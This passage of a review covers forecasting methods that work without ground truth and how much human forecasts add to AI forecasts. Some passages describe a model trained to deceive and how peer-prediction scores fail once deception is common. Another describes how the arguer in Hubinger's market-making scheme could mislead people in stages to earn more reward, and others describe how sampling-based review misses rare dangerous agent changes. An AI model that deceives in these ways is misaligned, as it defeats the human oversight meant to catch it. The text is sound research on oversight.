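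*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) compares different models' answers instead. A small model estimates how likely model A's answer is, then estimates it again after reading model B's answer. If the estimate rises from 10% to 30%, B scores ln(30/10), or about 1.10, for being informative. A model that had learned to deceive recovered most of its lost accuracy when trained on these scores, even though the small model was about one-sixtieth its size.

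The method was less reliable when deception was common. With a larger model making the estimates, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate answers tended to score higher.

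### Predicting a panel with a good record

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) ask people to predict the median forecast of a separate group with a strong record. People who expect that group to work hard and get close to the truth have reason to try to do the same.

To test this, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The accuracy group did slightly better than the panel group on a second measure, which covered the whole range of values people thought possible (p = 0.03).

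This is the best evidence that people will work at a question without being scored on the answer. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on actual outcomes. The experiment shows that people will try to match a target they trust, but it can't show that the panel would stay accurate if nobody could ever check it.

In a second study, two teams, each with about a dozen strong forecasters, estimated how 13 policies would affect US COVID-19 deaths. Forecasters earned more when their estimates were close to the other team's median. The teams couldn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both teams could still have made the same mistakes. In August 2020 their median forecast for deaths that year was 280,000, but the actual number was almost 379,000. In a survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported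 exactly what they believed.

The method gives people a reason to ignore anything they think the other team doesn't know. To address this, Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time. But if each has a 1% chance, as might happen with a well-hidden flaw in an AI's code, the team will miss it 61% of the time. Someone who has found the flaw could lose money by reporting it if the other team has missed it.

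In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring for forecasts of human extinction and similar disasters, which nobody can safely wait to check.

### Markets that settle themselves

The simplest way to settle a market without an outcome is to pay traders according to the final price. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as a bubble, because nothing outside it determines what a contract is worth. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so their accuracy isn't evidence that the method works.

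*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a more careful design. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 2%, the market closes after 50 forecasts on average. The last forecast stands in for the outcome, because the person who made it has seen everyone else's. Earlier forecasters earn money for moving the market's forecast towards the last one, while the last few forecasters receive a flat fee.

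Suppose the forecast is 50% and someone raises it to 70%. If the last forecast is r, the payment is proportional to

r ln(0.7/0.5) + (1 − r) ln(0.3/0.5).

This is +0.17 if the last forecast is 80% and −0.26 if it is 30%. Forecasters don't know who will be last, so they can't tailor their forecasts to a particular person's opinion.

The danger is that an early forecaster will try to influence the last one instead of being honest. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this influence fades as more people with independent information arrive. If everyone has a clue that points the right way 70% of the time, their formula guarantees that 45 later forecasters are enough. The early forecaster then expects the last forecast to be within one percentage point of her own honest estimate, whatever she reports. (Fewer might do, since the formula covers the worst case.)

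The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, don't mind financial risk, and start with the same beliefs. Different clues must lead to different estimates, and no clue can be too weak or too strong. The clues must also be independent once the truth is fixed, which may be the hardest condition to meet when people judge AI. If all 50 forecasters have read the same misleading explanation from the AI, the last one has seen 50 versions of one clue. Forecasters also profit from honesty only if they expect the others to be honest, so the assumptions need testing with real people and money.

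### A market in arguments

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a scheme that uses two AI models and a person. One model predicts what the person will think after hearing all the relevant arguments. The other writes an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The predictor then updates, and the cycle repeats until its predictions stop changing. After training, developers keep only the predictor.

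Suppose the question is whether a program is safe to install, and the predictor starts at 80% yes. The arguer points out that the program can delete files, which would lower the person's estimate to 30%. Once the predictor moves to 30%, the arguer gains most by pushing the other way, perhaps by showing that the program deletes only its own temporary files. If the person ends up at 75% and no further argument would change that, a well-trained predictor should answer 75% straight away next time. Hubinger compares this to a market price that is stable because it already reflects everything traders could do to change it.

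The arguer must care only about its next argument. If it planned ahead, it could release information in small pieces, or mislead the person and then correct itself. Moving someone honestly from 50% to 20% earns 30 points, but moving them up to 90% first earns 40 points, and moving them back down to 20% earns another 70. Hubinger thinks developers could check for this planning more easily than they could check for planning across many debates, but they would still need a reliable way to do it.

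Even a perfect predictor would reveal only what the person ends up believing. Hubinger accepts that false arguments may convince people more than true ones, as they can in debate. The process might also never settle if there is always another argument that would change the person's mind.

A commenter on his post argued that the scheme handles long problems worse than debate does. In the earlier dispute over 1,024 payments, a debate judge could find the error in ten rounds. In market making, the person has to reach the right total, not just decide which side is wrong. If each argument can add only two numbers, that takes about a thousand arguments. The person could accept the predictor's subtotals instead, but nobody would have checked them.

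Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version of Hubinger's proposal in which the same AI model played both the predictor and the arguer for up to ten rounds. Across five sets of questions, the final answers of Qwen 8B, a mid-sized model, were 11 to 18 percentage points more accurate than its first answers. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by −1.2 to +2.5 points. Some of the gain may have come just from the extra reasoning. No people took part, and the researchers didn't use the process to train the models or test an arguer that tried to deceive. Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, also left out the training, so neither trial tested the main part of the proposal.

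### Markets on decisions

A conditional contract is a bet that counts only if something else happens. One contract might pay out based on next year's unemployment rate if the government cuts a tax, and another if it doesn't. The organiser refunds the bets on whichever option the government rejects. Hanson, who invented the automated market maker, proposed using such markets to guide policy. Elected representatives would decide how to measure success, and the government would adopt a policy if traders expected more success with it than without it.

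The prices can mislead even when traders make no mistakes. Karger and colleagues give the example of a government that is more likely to order people to wear masks when an epidemic is bad. With invented numbers:

| | Severe epidemic | Mild epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this epidemic | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government orders masks | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths with masks | 80,000 | 16,000 |
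| Deaths without masks | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Suppose traders bet on how many people an epidemic will kill if the government orders masks and if it doesn't. Severe and mild epidemics are equally likely, and masks would cut deaths from 100,000 to 80,000 in a severe one and from 20,000 to 16,000 in a mild one. But the government is more likely to order masks when the epidemic is severe. If the chance of a severe epidemic is 80% when it orders them and 20% when it doesn't, traders should expect 0.8 × 80,000 + 0.2 × 16,000 = 67,200 deaths with the order and 0.2 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 20,000 = 36,000 without it. A government that took these forecasts as advice would reject a policy that saves 12,000 lives on average. A market on extra safety tests for AI could go wrong in the same way if companies run the tests mainly on models that already look dangerous.

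One solution is to make a few decisions by lottery and refund every bet on the others. Traders can't infer anything about the epidemic from a lottery result, so they would expect 48,000 deaths with masks and 60,000 without. But the lottery would sometimes force the government to carry out the worse policy, and traders would usually get their money back without learning anything.

Forecasters can also estimate the effect separately for each situation. In the example, separate forecasts for severe and mild epidemics would show that masks help in both. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast but manageable for AI. Alexander reports that at least one company does something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method can miss conditions that nobody thought to include, and AI still seems to be worse than top superforecasters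 at conditional questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times. If a city survives in 60 of 100 replays with a wall and 45 of 100 without one, the wall raises its chance of survival by about 15 points. Researchers can then score forecasts against that estimate. Alexander's account, from November 2026, gives no results. Real countries are harder to predict than a game, but the test could show whether AI systems mistake correlation for causation when they forecast the effects of a decision.

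### Volume, cost and manipulation

Organisers can sometimes turn a vague worry into a question whose answer will be revealed. "Is this plan safe?" might become "Will an outside auditor report a serious flaw by 31 March?" This is easy to score, but if the auditor misses a flaw, forecasters who wrongly thought the plan was safe will score better than those who expected the flaw to be reported. Good questions also take work to produce. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI system that turned 2,500 starting points into 1,499 usable questions. Its instructions favour questions whose answers are far from certain, which would exclude many questions about rare disasters.

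People are also slow. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Even a quick panel can't keep up with a large group of AI agents. If the agents make 10,000 code changes a day and three people spend ten minutes on each, reviewing one day's changes takes 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour days.

Reviewing a random 1% would take about six people and give a fair estimate of how often the agents make common mistakes. But if only ten of the 10,000 changes are dangerous, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of them. A company could have an AI choose the most suspicious changes for people to review, but reviewers would then see only the changes it flagged.

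Delay is also a problem in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that developers usually collect human ratings separately from training, so the model may have changed by the time it learns from them. In that paper's experiments, which used AI models as judges, a single critique was about as useful as a longer debate and took less computing. Qiu and colleagues' peer-prediction method needed about two to eight seconds of computing per question. Methods like these can keep pace with AI output because they don't involve people, but that also means they can't provide an independent human check.

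Once a crowd's verdict has consequences, some people will want to change it. In an ordinary market, a trader who corrects a manipulated price makes money when the outcome is revealed. If no outcome will be revealed, the trader profits only if later participants agree with the correction. In a self-resolving market, someone who secretly controls a tenth of the forecasters has about a 10% chance of making the last forecast, which determines everyone else's pay.

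Manipulating a decision market can be free. A rival who wants to stop a product launch can bet heavily that the product will sell badly. If the company believes the price and cancels the launch, the organiser refunds the rival's bets. A lottery makes this riskier for the rival, because the launch may go ahead anyway. Forecasters could manipulate reciprocal scoring by finding friends on another team and agreeing on their answers. To make this harder, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership secret and using more than two teams.

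## How does the human contribution shrink as models improve?

As AI forecasts improve, a combined forecast should give people less weight, and eventually none. People who forecast less accurately than the AI can still improve the combined forecast, but only while the AI makes mistakes that they don't fully share. Their contribution shrinks if they consult the AI before forecasting, and crowds of different AI models can replace part of it. The mathematics is simple, but there is little evidence on how far current models have reduced the human contribution.

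### When a less accurate crowd stops helping

Suppose that an AI and a human crowd forecast the same quantities, and that the errors of each average zero. Let σₐ be the typical size of the AI's errors (their standard deviation), σₕ the typical size of the crowd's, and ρ the correlation between the two. A mixture that gives the crowd a weight of w has an average squared error of

w²σₕ² + (1 − w)²σₐ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₐσₕ.

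This is lowest where its slope is zero. Half the slope is

wσₕ² − (1 − w)σₐ² + (1 − 2w)ρσₐσₕ,

and setting it to zero and collecting the terms in w gives

best human weight = (σₐ² − ρσₐσₕ) / (σₐ² + σₕ² − 2ρσₐσₕ).

This is the earlier formula for the best weight, rewritten in terms of each side's errors. The crowd's weight reaches zero when σₐ = ρσₕ. The table shows what happens as the AI improves while the crowd's typical error stays at 1 and the correlation at 0.5.

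| AI's typical error | Best human weight | Cut in squared error from adding the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

An AI with a typical error of 0.8 is clearly more accurate than the crowd, but adding the crowd still improves the result a good deal. At 0.6, the best weight for the crowd is 8%, and including it improves the result by only 1.3%, so most organisers would stop paying for the crowd well before it became useless. They could also easily make the result worse at that point, because giving the crowd more than twice its best weight is worse than ignoring it.

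At the threshold, people share every mistake that the AI still makes. If the AI overestimates a harvest by 3%, the crowd overestimates it by 3% too, on average, and people's other mistakes come on top. The gap between the two forecasts then gives no clue to which way the AI is wrong. (Past the threshold the best weight is slightly negative, so the ideal forecast would move away from the crowd's. Few organisers will ever have enough data to exploit that.)

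When people and an AI forecast the same events, part of their error is luck, which they share. For example, everyone who gives a fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads is off by half, whichever way it lands. The superforecasters' Brier score on ForecastBench was about 0.085 in January 2026. Suppose that 0.05 of this is luck and 0.035 comes from misjudging the true chances. If an AI has the same score and its misjudgments are unrelated to the superforecasters', their errors will still have a correlation of 0.59 (0.05/0.085). Luck cancels out when calculating the best weight for each side's forecasts, so the correlation that matters is the one between their misjudgments.

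If that correlation is 0.5, people stop helping when the AI's misjudgments add a quarter as much to its score as people's misjudgments add to theirs. The AI's score would then be about 0.059. Leading AI systems improved by 0.015 in the year to January 2026, and at that pace they would reach 0.059 less than two years after matching people's score. But this estimate uses an invented split between luck and misjudgment, and nobody knows the real one.

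The contest to pick successful Kickstarter projects allows a rough estimate from real data. An investor's ranking adds nothing to a model's if its correlation with the outcome equals the model's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the correlation between the two rankings. Csaszar and colleagues found correlations with the outcome of 0.74 for the best model and 0.45 for the best investor, so the investor would add nothing if the correlation between their rankings were 0.61. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the outcome. If it weighted the two equally, the correlation between their rankings was about 0.58, just below 0.61. The best weight for the investor would then have been about 5%, with no noticeable gain. With only 30 projects, the true correlation between the rankings could easily be above or below 0.61.

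### Do models' mistakes become more like people's?

Models might also share more of people's mistakes as they improve, which would bring the threshold closer. Younes Jeddi, Jose Segovia-Martin and Emile Servan-Schreiber (2026) reported an "accuracy-correlation effect". As *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, more accurate language models tend to make forecasts that correlate more strongly with the combined human forecast.

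A rising correlation between models' forecasts and the crowd's doesn't show that models are picking up people's errors. Two good weather forecasters agree more often than two bad ones because both are usually near the truth. Suppose the quantities to forecast have a variance of 1, the crowd's errors have a variance of 0.25, and a model's errors have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to the crowd's. The two sets of forecasts then have a correlation of 0.63. If the variance of the model's errors falls to 0.25, the correlation rises to 0.80, even though the errors are still unrelated.

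The evidence from prediction markets is mixed. Vaticinus Research found that newer models added no more to the market price than older ones did, even though models' ForecastBench scores had improved. This would happen if the models had mostly been learning what traders already knew. But Gu and colleagues found that three recent models scored better than prices on busy exchanges, which suggests the models had some information or judgment that wasn't reflected in the prices. Models that can look up the price also get closer to human forecasts simply by copying them.

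*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looks for shared biases by comparing how far three older models and the Metaculus crowd overestimated or underestimated the likelihood of events in five subject areas, such as technology and economics. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models inherited people's biases from their training data. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, so the patterns diverged. Neither figure is statistically significant, since each compares only five subject areas, and the later one is based on only 60 questions.

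### When the crowd consults AI

People who ask an AI before they forecast bring its mistakes into the crowd's forecast. If everyone moves halfway to the AI's forecast and the AI is 20 points too high, the crowd's forecast will be about 10 points too high, however many people take part. An organiser who then averages the crowd's forecast with the AI's gives people's own judgment a quarter of the weight, not half.

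People could reduce the problem by consulting different AIs if those AIs made different mistakes, but Spiro found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made similar ones on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points.

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how alike the models' mistakes were. The models worked only from each question and its background description. On the 414 questions whose answers they were less likely to have memorised, they scored between 0.212 and 0.248, little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Forecasters who know little about a set of events will share most of their errors through luck, even without a shared misconception. Spiro says people's errors in a crowd usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but he took that range from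 earlier research and did not measure it on the same questions.

He then tested whether the models' mistakes had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but it was also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, if a model's forecast was 20 points above the crowd's, the crowd rose by about half a point. The true effect could be from a fall of half a point to a rise of 1.5 points.

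This was a weak test of how much forecasters now rely on AI. Spiro took the second reading of the crowd's forecast from February 2023 onwards, when many forecasters had barely begun to use ChatGPT, and the three models were newer than any they could have consulted. The Metaculus crowd was also far more accurate than the models, scoring 0.084 against 0.161 for the best of them (lower is better), so its members had little reason to defer to a chatbot. Forecasters have more reason to do so now that AI is about as accurate as the best of them. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI, but this is one forecaster's account, without figures.

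In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. The researchers estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of their text that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The study was small, and people are more tempted to use a chatbot for a summary than for a one-click rating. Still, a company that pays people to check its AI could receive another AI's judgments instead of theirs.

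### Crowds made of AI models

AI overtook ordinary crowds before it caught up with the best forecasters. On ForecastBench, the general public's median forecast once ranked second, behind the superforecasters. By October 2025, language models had passed it, according to *How well can large language models predict the future*.

An organiser who wants many opinions can also ask many models. Douven describes an experiment in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people. But the experiment used only 31 questions, so it could have detected only a large difference. The models also leaned towards "yes", as Spiro's did, and adding more models with the same lean doesn't correct it.

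A large crowd of bots can be much worse than a small, well-chosen one. Wilson reports that in the summer 2026 season of FutureEval, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while the top ten scored −0.26. A score of −12.08 is equivalent to giving the right outcome a probability of about 62% when the Pros gave it 70%. The full crowd was about as far behind the Pros as the best ten bots of summer 2024, which scored −11.3. Pooling forecasts can cancel unrelated mistakes, but it can't make up for many weak bots that are wrong in the same direction.

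Different models' errors can overlap almost completely. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which were right about 60% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was right 59.9% of the time, no better than one model alone. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so the three together were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

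Choosing models for their differences helps more than adding copies of the same model. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination took two forecasts from their own model, trained specially for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were less like those of the other leading models. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, compared with less than 0.1 for GPT-5 or Gemini, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

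Even Grok's contribution was modest, about the same as raising a correct 70% forecast to 71%. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, also picked the best team using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no margins of error.

Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker models combined could match a stronger one. They used ForecastBench forecasts from 70 models, arranged in 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered the same questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the group's best model, using weights learned from other forecasts. But only 28% of all pairs did so with learned weights, and only 6% with a plain average. Peng and colleagues identified the successful pairs after seeing the results, so someone who had to choose a pair in advance would succeed less often than 11 times in 16. Larger teams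 hardly helped, with teams of three succeeding in 12 groups and teams of four or five in 11.

These results raise the standard people have to meet. A second model costs far less than a human panel, so a panel is worth hiring only if it adds more than the best extra model would. In the Kickstarter contest, pairing the best model with a second strong model worked better than pairing it with the best investor.

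Crowds of models still need fresh information, though. Douven's 15 models had no web search. On 94 questions that resolved after all their training cutoffs, combining their forecasts with weights learned from earlier questions was more accurate than any single model. But the models were still much less accurate than the market, even when he used the market's price from each model's cutoff date. Leading models also looked 35.8% better than small ones on the full set of questions, but only 8.9% better on the 94 later ones. A search tool can supply recent news only after someone has reported it.

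AI may also replace human raters where people tend to judge by superficial features. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared two ways of rating forecasters' explanations. Average human ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. A score based on reasoning patterns that language models detect in the text reached 0.23, which is still low. People gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The gap between the two methods was smaller in identifying good forecasters rather than good forecasts (0.50 for the score and 0.40 for the human ratings). Human raters might do better with different instructions.

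### What slows the decline

Organisers can use the differences between people. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* describes an experiment in which some people judged the chances of each result in 48 matches by intuition, and others by careful analysis. The table shows the gap between their average forecasts and the betting odds, in percentage points.

| Crowd | Two people | Ten people |
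|---|---|---|
| All analytical | 18.5 | 16.2 |
| All intuitive | 16.8 | 14.7 |
| Half of each | 13.9 | 11.1 |

One person of each kind did slightly better than ten intuitive people, though the difference could be due to chance. The experiment measures the benefit of mixing people who think differently, but it didn't include an AI, so it can't show whether a mixed crowd would catch more of an AI's mistakes. It may be harder to get the same variety from a model by telling it to think differently, as Byun and Wilder found with GPT-5. They recommend that developers train and test models for how much they add to human judgment, as well as for accuracy.

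AI tools that make people more accurate can either prolong or end the usefulness of human forecasts, depending on how much they also make people's errors resemble the AI's. In the earlier example, a crowd with a typical error of 1 should get 8% of the weight when combined with an AI with a typical error of 0.6. Suppose an AI assistant cuts people's error by 24%, as one of the two assistants did in the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues. If the correlation with the AI's errors stays at 0.5, the crowd's best weight rises to 27%, and adding the crowd cuts the AI's squared error by 10% instead of 1.3%. If the assistant also raises the correlation to 0.8, the crowd's best weight falls to zero, even though people are more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy but not the change in correlation.

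Organisers can protect people's independence by collecting their forecasts before showing them the AI's. Several experiments have measured the benefit, mostly using AI forecasters. Tiwari and colleagues' models could add about half as much to a forecast after seeing it. In the experiment where models improved after seeing the median human forecast, a plain average of separate human and AI forecasts was more accurate still. Xu and colleagues report that AI agents copy one another less when each starts with different evidence, and that discussion helps groups of different models but not groups made up of the same model.

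Keeping people independent is harder because they can open a chatbot in another window. In a follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of online workers used a language model when nobody told them not to. Asking them not to, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut that share by about half.

Organisers could also record people's unaided forecasts and recalculate the best weight to give them every season, but this takes a lot of questions. Suppose people and AI both score about 0.085 and typically disagree by 10 percentage points. With 99 shared questions, as in FutureEval's spring season, the margin of error on the human weight would be about ±0.57, so an organiser couldn't tell whether people deserved half the weight or none. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take roughly 3,000 questions, or 750 if they typically disagreed by 20 points. At FutureEval's pace,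 even 750 would take two and a half years, and the models would have changed by then.
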